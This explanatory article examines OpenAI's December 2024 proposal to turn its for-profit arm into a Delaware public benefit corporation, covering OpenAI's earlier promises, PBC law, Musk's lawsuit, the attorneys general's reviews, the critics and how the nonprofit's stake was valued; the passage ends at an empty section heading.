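# OpenAI's December 2024 plan to become a Delaware public benefit corporation

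## What OpenAI had promised, and what the December 2024 plan would have changed

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. From 2019 that charity, OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit"), controlled a for-profit arm that raised money from investors and sold the products. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. The for-profit arm would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a stated public good together with shareholders' interests. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work. Former employees, the co-founder Elon Musk and civic groups fought the proposal, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 on terms that the two states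 had negotiated.

### From charity to capped profit

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Backers including Musk, Sam Altman (later the chief executive) and Amazon Web Services together committed $1 billion. OpenAI received far less. According to its December post (OpenAI, 2024), cash donations came to $137 million. Computing credits and discounts added more than $100 million.

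In 2018 OpenAI added a Charter, a page of principles for carrying out its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty", its duty to act in someone else's interest, was to humanity. It also feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The promise would typically apply once such a project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not define which projects would count as value-aligned, so it had considerable room to decide that the promise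 did not yet apply.

The work turned out to need more computing power than donations could pay for. In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that could offer stakes to investors and staff (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled it. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's obligation to the Charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at any one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

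The structure's new feature was a limit on investors' returns, hence the name "capped-profit". First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and anything the stake earned beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The round raised more than $100 million, so the first backers together could collect more than $10 billion before reaching the cap. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected the multiple to fall. Altman apparently put it in single digits by 2021, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. One purpose of the cap was to share the profits of AGI with the public. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also said that without a limit it would have an incentive to chase ever more value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

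OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it might update its structure as the world changed, while remaining committed "legally and personally" to the mission. On a fair reading, its promise to put the mission first did not oblige it to keep the partnership forever.

The nonprofit was also meant to have final control over AGI itself. Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would license some technology short of AGI to pay for its work, but would refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission. Altman went further in May 2023, saying in *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate* that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". How much that reservation covered depended on what counted as AGI. The contract with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, reportedly included in its definition a profit target of at least $100 billion in investor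 returns, according to The Information, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). If so, a system could outperform most workers and still not count as AGI under the contract.

### What a public benefit corporation is

A PBC is a for-profit corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and one or more public benefits that the company names in its certificate of incorporation. The statute does not rank or weight these considerations. By contrast, directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may look after workers or neighbours only so far as this serves shareholders.

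A public benefit corporation's duties are hard to enforce. People with an interest in the public benefit cannot sue over it, because directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders can claim that a board failed to balance the public benefit with other interests, and only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, a 2% holding was worth about $3 billion. Directors meet their duties if they inform themselves before deciding, have no personal stake in the outcome and avoid any choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its own rules require wider disclosure.

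When OpenAI made its proposal, courts had hardly tested these rules. The law professor Michael Dorff said in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* that "none of this has been litigated", referring to whether a PBC could turn down a takeover for the sake of its values. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the first ruling on what PBC directors owe shareholders in a change of control, issued in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies, had run short of cash and accepted a rescue that could raise two lenders' share of its stock from about 25% to about 85%, at $2.25 a share compared with $15.50 in its last funding round. Shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal.

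When a conventional company sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available (the Revlon rule). The Delaware Court of Chancery held that this rule cannot bind PBC directors and dismissed the suit. The plaintiffs had challenged only the search for a better price, and had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the other interests at stake. A PBC board that accepts less money for the sake of its public benefit therefore has strong protection, and nothing in the court's reasoning would deny the same protection to a careful board that gives more weight to its investors' interests.

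### The December post and the case for it

OpenAI's board set three objectives in the post: to choose the structure best for the mission's long-term success, to make the nonprofit sustainable, and to equip each arm to do its part. For the first, it planned a PBC with "ordinary shares of stock" and the OpenAI mission as its public benefit. For the second, OpenAI would convert the nonprofit's existing interest into PBC shares "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors". This, it wrote, would produce one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. For the third, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire leaders and staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI did not give a figure for the nonprofit's stake or explain who would choose the PBC's directors. Hays (2024) concluded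 the same day, in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, that the nonprofit would no longer have a controlling role.

OpenAI's first argument for the plan was that it needed more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion. By the end of 2024 major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI said it had to raise "more capital than we'd imagined". It wrote that investors were willing to provide the money, but that at this scale they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The terms of its latest round, worth $6.6 billion, also let investors ask for their money back if OpenAI did not reorganise within two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming reports, OpenAI details plans to turn into a for-profit company* (2024).

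OpenAI had also argued since the Charter that it had to be a leading AI developer, because safety and policy advocacy alone would not be enough. If that is right, even perfect control over a company that has fallen behind would do little for the mission. Holding shares could also benefit the nonprofit. Its claim on profits above the caps would pay out only if investors first reached their limits, whereas shares have value from the start and could support charitable work much sooner. The PBC's founding document would include the mission, and OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and xAI already used the same legal form.

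This is a good case for dropping the cap but a much weaker one for dropping the charity's control. Investors can hold ordinary shares in a company whose directors a charity appoints. OpenAI's only stated reason against this was that the existing structure did not allow the board to "directly consider the interests of those who would finance ...". Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, answered that the board could already consider those interests when doing so advanced the mission, but could not favour them at the mission's expense.

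Investors may well have objected to the nonprofit's control because its board had abruptly dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. OpenAI's post did not mention this. In May 2025, however, OpenAI announced that it would replace the capped-profit structure but keep the nonprofit in control, which casts doubt on the idea that raising the money required ending both.

### The promises beside the plan

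| Promise | What OpenAI had committed to | The December plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's board controls the for-profit arm (2019) | The PBC runs and controls the business; the nonprofit holds shares | Dropped |
| Mission before profit | The Charter comes first, even at investors' expense (2019) | Directors balance the mission against shareholders' and other interests | Weakened |
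| Profit cap | Returns above an agreed multiple go to the nonprofit (2019) | Ordinary shares on conventional terms; nothing on what becomes of the cap | Dropped by implication |
| AGI governance | The nonprofit governs AGI (2023) | Nothing | Unmentioned; would lapse by default |
| Stop and assist | OpenAI helps a safety-conscious project that is about to reach AGI first (2018) | Nothing | Unmentioned |

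The plan would have left none of the five promises fully intact. The table omits the 2015 ideal of research free from any need for financial return because OpenAI had already compromised it in 2019, when it took on investors.

OpenAI did not say what would happen to the nonprofit's claim to govern AGI, and that silence worked against the nonprofit. The claim rested on the nonprofit's control of the company and on licences that excluded AGI. Once the PBC owned the technology and the nonprofit was one shareholder among several, the claim would have had no basis unless new terms provided one. OpenAI also said in the post that it had come to see its mission as "a continuous objective", and not merely as building one particular system. If AGI is no longer treated as a single event, a right that takes effect when it arrives loses much of its meaning.

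The stop-and-assist pledge also depended on nonprofit control. The open letter noted that Altman had named the freedom to stand aside for another organisation as a benefit of the nonprofit structure. The October 2025 agreements with the two states required the PBC to adopt the Charter, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that the pledge is absent from the PBC's certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company.

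In April 2026, Altman (2026) published a new set of commitments, *Our principles*. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention of stepping aside in them and concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so. That conclusion goes too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026 with the pledge in it (Not For Private Gain, 2026). However, OpenAI had given little public sign of how it regards the obligation.

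### The mission as one interest among several

OpenAI wrote in its December post that its plan was a PBC with "the OpenAI mission as its public benefit interest". This contradicts Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement that OpenAI "had not committed" to making the charitable mission the PBC's public benefit. The critics' best defense is that the board was still "evaluating" the structure and had published no draft certificate, so the post stated an intention that was not binding. They had better reason to doubt that the nonprofit would keep the same mission, given the description of its future work.

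The mission the PBC would have taken over was also short. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the nonprofit's tax filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI had removed the word "safely" and cut its mission statement to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

Even with the mission in its certificate, a PBC would have given its directors different duties. Suppose a new model is ready to sell and the safety staff want six more months of tests. The nonprofit's directors owe their duty to the charitable purpose. If that purpose calls for the delay, they must accept it, and investors' losses count only so far as they affect the mission. A PBC's directors must weigh those losses in their own right. They could still choose the delay, and after the MPower ruling they could probably defend it against angry shareholders, but they could also release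 the model and defend that decision. Directors would have been free to put the mission first but no longer required to, which makes it matter a great deal who picks them. In a company with ordinary shares and no special voting rights, the shareholders as a body pick the directors.

The open letter argued that only shareholders with strong financial reasons to favour profit could challenge in court how the directors balanced profit against the public benefit. This overlooks the nonprofit, which would have been a large shareholder with a charitable purpose and would very likely have held well over the 2% of shares needed to sue. But it could have sued only after the directors had acted, and it would have had to overcome the safe harbour protecting their decisions, to obtain less than it could previously have ordered as the controlling body.

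### Brundage and Leike

Two former senior employees objected within a day, and The Decoder collected their statements. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, saw "red flags". OpenAI had not explained how it would distribute voting rights, and Brundage feared that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the PBC would give the PBC licence to become a "normal company". He wanted the original mission to govern product decisions too, including pricing and safety measures.

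Jan Leike, who had left for Anthropic in May 2024 after harshly criticising OpenAI's safety practices, objected to the charity's new programme. In Leike's view, OpenAI was replacing the task of making AGI go well for everyone with "much less ambitious" work in health care, education and science. "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI," wrote Leike, who proposed that the nonprofit support AI governance, safety and alignment research, and efforts to soften AI's effects on the job market.

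OpenAI could have satisfied much of Leike's complaint by rewriting the nonprofit's grant programme, without changing the PBC. Satisfying Brundage's would have required giving the nonprofit a say in how the company prices, tests and releases its models, which money could not supply.

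## Who could block the plan, and how they tried

Charities have no shareholders to sue directors who misuse funds, and the intended beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit, humanity, cannot sue as a group. US states therefore give this job to their attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

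Anyone other than an attorney general needs standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court, and charity law grants it sparingly. California's rule against self-dealing by a charity's directors, for example, allows suits only by the attorney general, the charity itself, its current members, directors and officers, and "relators" (private people who sue with the attorney general's permission). Elon Musk tried to use this rule against OpenAI. He had co-founded it and given it more than $44 million, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), because he had left in 2018 and was no longer a member.

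### The two states' reviews

Delaware could review the plan because OpenAI had incorporated the nonprofit there, so Delaware law set its directors' duties. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation must advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. California could also review the plan, since OpenAI had its headquarters there and had registered with the state's Registry of Charitable Trusts in 2017. Either state's attorney general could challenge the plan in court without a dispute over standing, and one state's approval did not bind the other.

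Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, eleven weeks before OpenAI's December post, in response to news of the conversion plan. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. The Delaware Department of Justice says that from the start she wanted the safety mission to come before the PBC's financial interests, the nonprofit to keep control, and the nonprofit to be treated fairly in money and in access to technology. The December plan would not have kept the nonprofit in control. But the department listed these concerns in October 2025, after the negotiations were over, and Jennings may have put them to OpenAI less clearly a year earlier.

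The start date of California's review is less clear. In October 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been investigating "over the last year and a half" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Taken literally, that puts the start around April 2024, months before the restructuring became news. Bonta may have been rounding up, or the office may already have been looking at OpenAI for other reasons. The investigation was public by January 2025, when CalMatters (2025) reported on it. Neither state had gone to court against the plan by May 2025.

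### Musk's request for an injunction

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, then sued again in federal court that August. By November the federal suit contained 26 claims, and Musk's fellow plaintiffs were Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, and xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023. The plaintiffs asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop OpenAI from taking any step towards conversion until a trial.

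To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must normally show that they are likely to win at trial and to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order would benefit the public. Federal courts in California can also grant one when the plaintiff hasn't shown that success is likely, if the case raises "serious questions", the hardships tip sharply towards the plaintiff, and the other two requirements are met.

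On 4 March 2025 the judge refused all four of the plaintiffs' requests. Three had little to do with the nonprofit's purpose, or failed before the judge reached that question. xAI had offered mainly newspaper articles to show that OpenAI told investors not to fund its competitors. The complaint about two people serving Microsoft and OpenAI at once came after both had left OpenAI's board. The self-dealing claim failed for lack of standing.

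The remaining claim was that Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money only for the purpose for which he gave it. Musk had no signed gift agreement, but that did not defeat the claim, because California courts prefer to treat a gift with a purpose as a trust rather than as a conditional gift, which the donor can take back. He still had to prove the terms from emails and social media posts.

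Some of the emails helped Musk's case. In June 2015 Sam Altman outlined a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017, annoyed by talk of a for-profit, Musk told the founders to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and refused further funding until they committed themselves. Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Other emails helped Musk much less. In February 2016 he had written that "whatever it takes" to hire the best people was fine, which does not suggest a donor setting limits. There was also evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit.

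The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had solicited the donations on these terms, but called Musk's chance of success "a toss-up". This seems a fair reading of the emails. Musk set his clearest condition in September 2017, and OpenAI later told the court that his direct donations stopped that year. So for most of the money, he had to rely on a shared understanding instead of an explicit demand.

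The rest of the ruling was much less favorable to OpenAI. If a trust existed, the judge wrote, preventing its breach would serve the public, and the balance of hardships "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". The founding certificate described OpenAI as "not organized for the private gain of any person", and Altman and Greg Brockman had pledged not to use it to enrich themselves, so the judge saw nothing unfair in keeping OpenAI's corporate form unchanged while the case moved quickly. The judge also wrote that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit would cause "significant and irreparable harm".

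It is unclear why a toss-up did not satisfy the looser test. The judge described that test but did not apply it separately to the trust claim, reasoning that every other factor depended on whether a trust existed. Musk had also weakened his claim of irreparable harm by offering $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets days after the hearing. Instead of an injunction, the judge offered an early trial in autumn 2025 on the trust claim and possibly the related contract claims. Fortune (2025) reported that the case would now depend only on whether the founders had made a binding trust.

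The judge also let Musk sue as a settlor, meaning someone who puts property into a trust. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, an older summary of American trust law, denies settlors of charitable trusts that right. The *Restatement (Third)* allows such suits, and the judge followed "the modern trend". OpenAI could therefore still face legal challenges even if it satisfied two state officials.

Musk and Zilis asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to make them relators, which would have let them sue on the state's behalf. In April 2025, Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Musk's bid for the company seems to have been one reason. Musk's lawyer replied that Bonta had misunderstood the bid and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if the nonprofit structure stayed unchanged, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit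 against OpenAI*.

### The verdict of May 2026

The trial took place in spring 2026, after OpenAI had completed its restructuring. By then, four of the original 26 claims were set for trial, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). Musk wanted the for-profit structure unwound, Altman removed from the board and up to $150 billion in damages paid to the charity. The two sides still disagreed over whether a charitable trust existed. According to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026), Musk argued that OpenAI had solicited his gifts and that California law let a donor whose gifts had been solicited sue over their misuse, while OpenAI argued that there was no legal or factual basis for a trust.

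The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. After three weeks of testimony, it took less than two hours to find that Musk had brought his claims too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The time limit for breach of charitable trust was three years, and Musk sued in August 2024, so the period reached back to August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the profit caps.

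The jury's role was advisory, so the judge made the decision, adopting the verdict as the court's own and dismissing the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the judge as having been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" because so much evidence supported the finding.

The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict was "not a technical decision", and he had a point as far as Musk was concerned. But nobody decided whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust or broken one. The ruling also doesn't show that a state would have been too late, since California's Government Code gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust.

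Musk promised to appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, complaining of "a calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he filed. An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, such as the date by which Musk should have known of the breach.

### A competitor, campaigners and former staff

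Meta wrote to California Attorney General Rob Bonta on 12 December 2024, two weeks before OpenAI published its plan. Meta's main argument, according to Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024), was that start-ups would learn to enjoy a nonprofit's advantages until they were about to make money. Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI's for-profit conversion too* quotes Meta's warning about ventures that are "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable".

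Meta, which was building rival AI models, and Musk, through xAI, both stood to gain if OpenAI found it harder to raise money. OpenAI emphasised the rivalry, calling the injunction request an "evidence-free effort to harass a competitor", according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*. The judge later allowed evidence about xAI at trial because it bore on Musk's credibility and financial incentives. These motives don't answer Meta's point about tax-favoured start-ups, and the judge had expressed much the same worry in March 2025. But the tax advantage is easy to exaggerate, because donors gave OpenAI only a small fraction of what investors put in during the October 2024 round alone.

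Encode, a youth-led AI safety campaign group with no competing product, filed an amicus brief (a submission from a non-party) on 27 December 2024, the day OpenAI posted its plan. The brief supported only the part of Musk's motion that concerned the conversion. OpenAI and Microsoft did not consent to the filing, but the court accepted it.

Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) bases its argument on the difference between a nonprofit board's duties and a PBC board's. It also points to a power that OpenAI's December post left out. In an October 2022 text message, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". A nonprofit holding ordinary shares could not do this.

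Encode's most ambitious argument was that control over AGI was a charitable asset that no price could match. OpenAI had told investors that money might matter little after AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". Encode asked what a buyer could offer in return if that were true. The argument works well against OpenAI because it relies only on OpenAI's own predictions. But someone who expects several companies to reach AGI gradually can reasonably think that control of one of them has a price, even if it is very high.

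Two computer scientists supported the brief in a press release from Encode (2024). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, objected that OpenAI had received tax and other benefits based on its safety promises and now wanted to break those promises. Stuart Russell of Berkeley said that a nonprofit without the power to stop OpenAI from endangering humanity would be giving up "its own reason for existing".

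A coalition of California charities and labour groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta in January 2025 and again in April, with more than 50 organisations. It argued that OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets. It wanted their full value to go to charities independent of the company, so a foundation run by OpenAI's own directors would not have satisfied it, however well funded.

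On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them to work there. They offered first-hand evidence that people had relied on OpenAI's promises, which neither Meta nor Encode could provide. The judge refused the brief because of that evidence, saying the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues then before the court, according to the order quoted in the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*. By then the court had accepted a brief from Delaware's attorney general.

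Later in April, the open letter Not For Private Gain asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. It treated the loss of control as a breach of the charity's purpose that no payment could remedy, a position closer to Encode's than to the California coalition's. Nisan Stiennon, an engineer at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, argued that the nonprofit's duty to humanity "precludes giving up that control" (AP, *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*).

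OpenAI's lawyers sent California Attorney General Rob Bonta a letter defending the restructuring and attacking its critics. A freelance journalist obtained the letter and concluded, in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, that OpenAI most feared anything that might slow its fundraising.

### The subpoenas

OpenAI also used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to the door at dinner time with a subpoena. OpenAI wanted Calvin's private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked for a list of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists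 and congressional offices. The San Francisco Foundation also received a subpoena.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had been quick to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI was therefore entitled to ask whether Musk was backing OpenAI's critics. Calvin and Johnston both denied taking Musk's money. Calvin accepted that OpenAI might have asked about Musk's funding in good faith, but considered the demand for messages about a pending bill intimidation.

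Kwon's explanation accounts for part of what OpenAI asked for. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and a litigant may reasonably want to know who paid for it. But his explanation does not account for why OpenAI needed a watchdog's press contacts or an advocate's correspondence with legislators. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

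### What changed OpenAI's mind

By the time the subpoenas became public, OpenAI had dropped the part of the plan that most of these critics objected to. When it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, it said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice described its own role more strongly, writing that OpenAI had changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

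Both accounts are self-serving, since Jennings had reason to claim credit and OpenAI had reason not to give Musk any. Still, the attorneys general probably mattered most. They had clear authority to sue, and even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have used up much of the two years its investors had given it to reorganise.

Musk's case probably added to the pressure. In May 2025 nobody knew that it would fail because it was filed too late, and the judge had already written that an injunction would be fair if a trust existed. Even if the two states had agreed to end the nonprofit's control, OpenAI would have had to defend that change at an early trial.

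The campaigners' influence is harder to trace. Not For Private Gain published its letter less than two weeks before the reversal, but by then Delaware's review had been under way for more than six months, so the letter is very unlikely to have started the talks. It may have made the December plan harder for two elected officials to accept. The California coalition got less of what it wanted, because the May revision kept the charity's assets with OpenAI's own nonprofit.

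## What the nonprofit was to be paid

A charity that gives up something valuable must receive fair value in return. Otherwise, its directors could let investors have its property for less than it is worth, and the investors would keep the difference at the public's expense. OpenAI promised in its December post that independent advisers would do a valuation, but it did not explain the hard part, which was what they would be valuing.

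### What the nonprofit owned

The nonprofit's existing equity was the easiest thing to price. OpenAI never published the size of this holding, but Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement cites a 2023 Reuters report that put it at about 2%. At the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, a 2% stake would be worth about $3 billion.

The nonprofit was also entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. This claim could end up being worth nothing or more than the rest of the company.

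Finally, the nonprofit had control of OpenAI's business and rights over AGI. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialise it if that seemed best for humanity. OpenAI and Microsoft ended the licence's exclusion of AGI in October 2025.

People disagreed about whether anyone could put a price on control of the company. Encode and Not For Private Gain argued that no payment could make up for losing it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, treated the control rights as a very expensive asset. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he argued that a fair deal would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, because the nonprofit was selling the promise of AGI going well, which could make the company worth trillions. By promising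 an independent valuation, OpenAI assumed that advisers could calculate a price.

Buyers taking over a company regularly pay more than the market price of its shares because they expect to earn more by running it themselves. But the nonprofit's control mattered mostly because the nonprofit could use it to forgo profit, for example by delaying a product or holding AGI back, and no buyer pays for the power to earn less. A charity's directors can learn from a market price how much investors would pay to end the charity's control, but Encode was right that the price does not measure what the public would lose.

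Under the May revision, the nonprofit would keep the power to choose the PBC's directors, so nobody had to put a price on a complete loss of control. It would still give up its direct management of the business and its claim to profits above the caps.

### From $30 billion to $130 billion

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit's stake might be worth about $30 billion. From that figure, Not For Private Gain calculated that the stake would be 19% of the company at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 9% at the $340 billion at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money that January.

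The lower end is probably closer to the truth. Two months later the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money and $300 billion with all of it. At that valuation, the nonprofit would have received 10%.

Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI announced the May revision, its chair, Bret Taylor, declined to say how large the nonprofit's stake would be. In September OpenAI said the stake would be worth more than $100 billion. The final stake, in October 2025, was 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

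The stake's value had more than quadrupled since January, partly because the company had become more valuable. If the $30 billion was 10% of OpenAI, the nonprofit's share of the company rose by a factor of 2.6 and the rest of the gain came from the higher valuation. If it was 19%, the share rose by only about a third. Either way, the nonprofit got a better deal than the one reported in January, but how much better depends on a valuation that OpenAI never published.

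The old 2% holding would have been worth about $10 billion in a $500 billion company. So the other $120 billion was, very roughly, payment for the above-cap profits and whatever authority the nonprofit gave up.

### Caps against shares

An invented example shows why it is so hard to say whether that price was fair. Suppose that investors may take the first $100 billion that OpenAI ever pays out and the nonprofit takes everything after that. Now suppose that the nonprofit swaps this claim for a flat 26% of all payouts. (The example ignores the nonprofit's own small equity stake and the timing of payments.)

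| Total paid out over OpenAI's life | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit gets the same amount under either arrangement when the total is about $135 billion, because 26% of that total equals the total minus $100 billion. It does better with shares only if the total is lower. At $1 trillion, it gets more than three times as much under the caps.

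Nobody knows in advance how much OpenAI will pay out, and that uncertainty favours the caps. If there is a 90% chance that OpenAI pays out only $20 billion and a 10% chance that it pays out $1 trillion, the average payout is $118 billion, which is below the break-even point. Even so, the capped claim would be worth $90 billion on average, all of it from the $1 trillion outcome, while the shares would be worth $31 billion. Someone who expects OpenAI to become an ordinary successful company should therefore prefer the shares, and someone who believes what OpenAI has said about the economic effects of AGI should prefer the caps.

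The comparison assumes that OpenAI earns the same amount under either arrangement, but OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough money with the caps in place. If total payouts would have been $200 billion with the caps and $500 billion without them, a 26% stake would raise the nonprofit's share from $100 billion to $130 billion. But the investors' share would rise from $100 billion to $370 billion, and a board bargaining hard for the charity could have asked for more of that gain. Mowshowitz's claim that the nonprofit should have kept more than half of the shares is much easier to defend as an opening position in that negotiation than as a calculation of fair value.

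The real break-even point is unknown because OpenAI has not published the caps that were in force in 2025. It is always about 1.35 times the total that investors could collect before reaching their caps, so caps adding up to $1 trillion would put it at $1.35 trillion. Without the actual caps, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's own financial projections fell above or below it. Not For Private Gain proposed a sensible test, whether the new package matched the expected value of the old rights on the projections that OpenAI had shown investors, and considered a match unlikely.

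### The warrant

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the warrant pays out if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that threshold when the warrant expires, the more equity the nonprofit gets. If the company starts at a valuation of $500 billion, a tenfold rise in its share price would make it worth about $5 trillion, or more if it has issued new shares in the meantime.

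This gives back part of what the nonprofit lost when the caps were removed, since its portion again grows when OpenAI does extraordinarily well. But it does nothing for the nonprofit in the wide range of outcomes between breaking even and the tenfold mark. If the real caps were close to those in the example, OpenAI could become one of the most valuable companies in the world and the nonprofit would still receive far less than before. OpenAI described the extra equity as "significant" but did not disclose the number of shares.

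Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant would reward speed. The nonprofit's directors can halt the release of a dangerous model, and they now have a financial reason to allow it. The caps had a similar effect, because a nonprofit that collects every dollar above a threshold also profits when the company grows very large and loses nothing extra when a gamble fails. The warrant adds a deadline, since success in 2041 would come too late to count. OpenAI's account of the terms makes this a little less worrying than Not For Private Gain suggested, because the test is the share price at the end of the 15 years and reaching the target early earns nothing extra. A short delay for safety tests in 2027 should barely affect the price in 2040, unless the directors believe that a few months' delay could make OpenAI lose its lead permanently.

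### Musk's $97.4 billion offer

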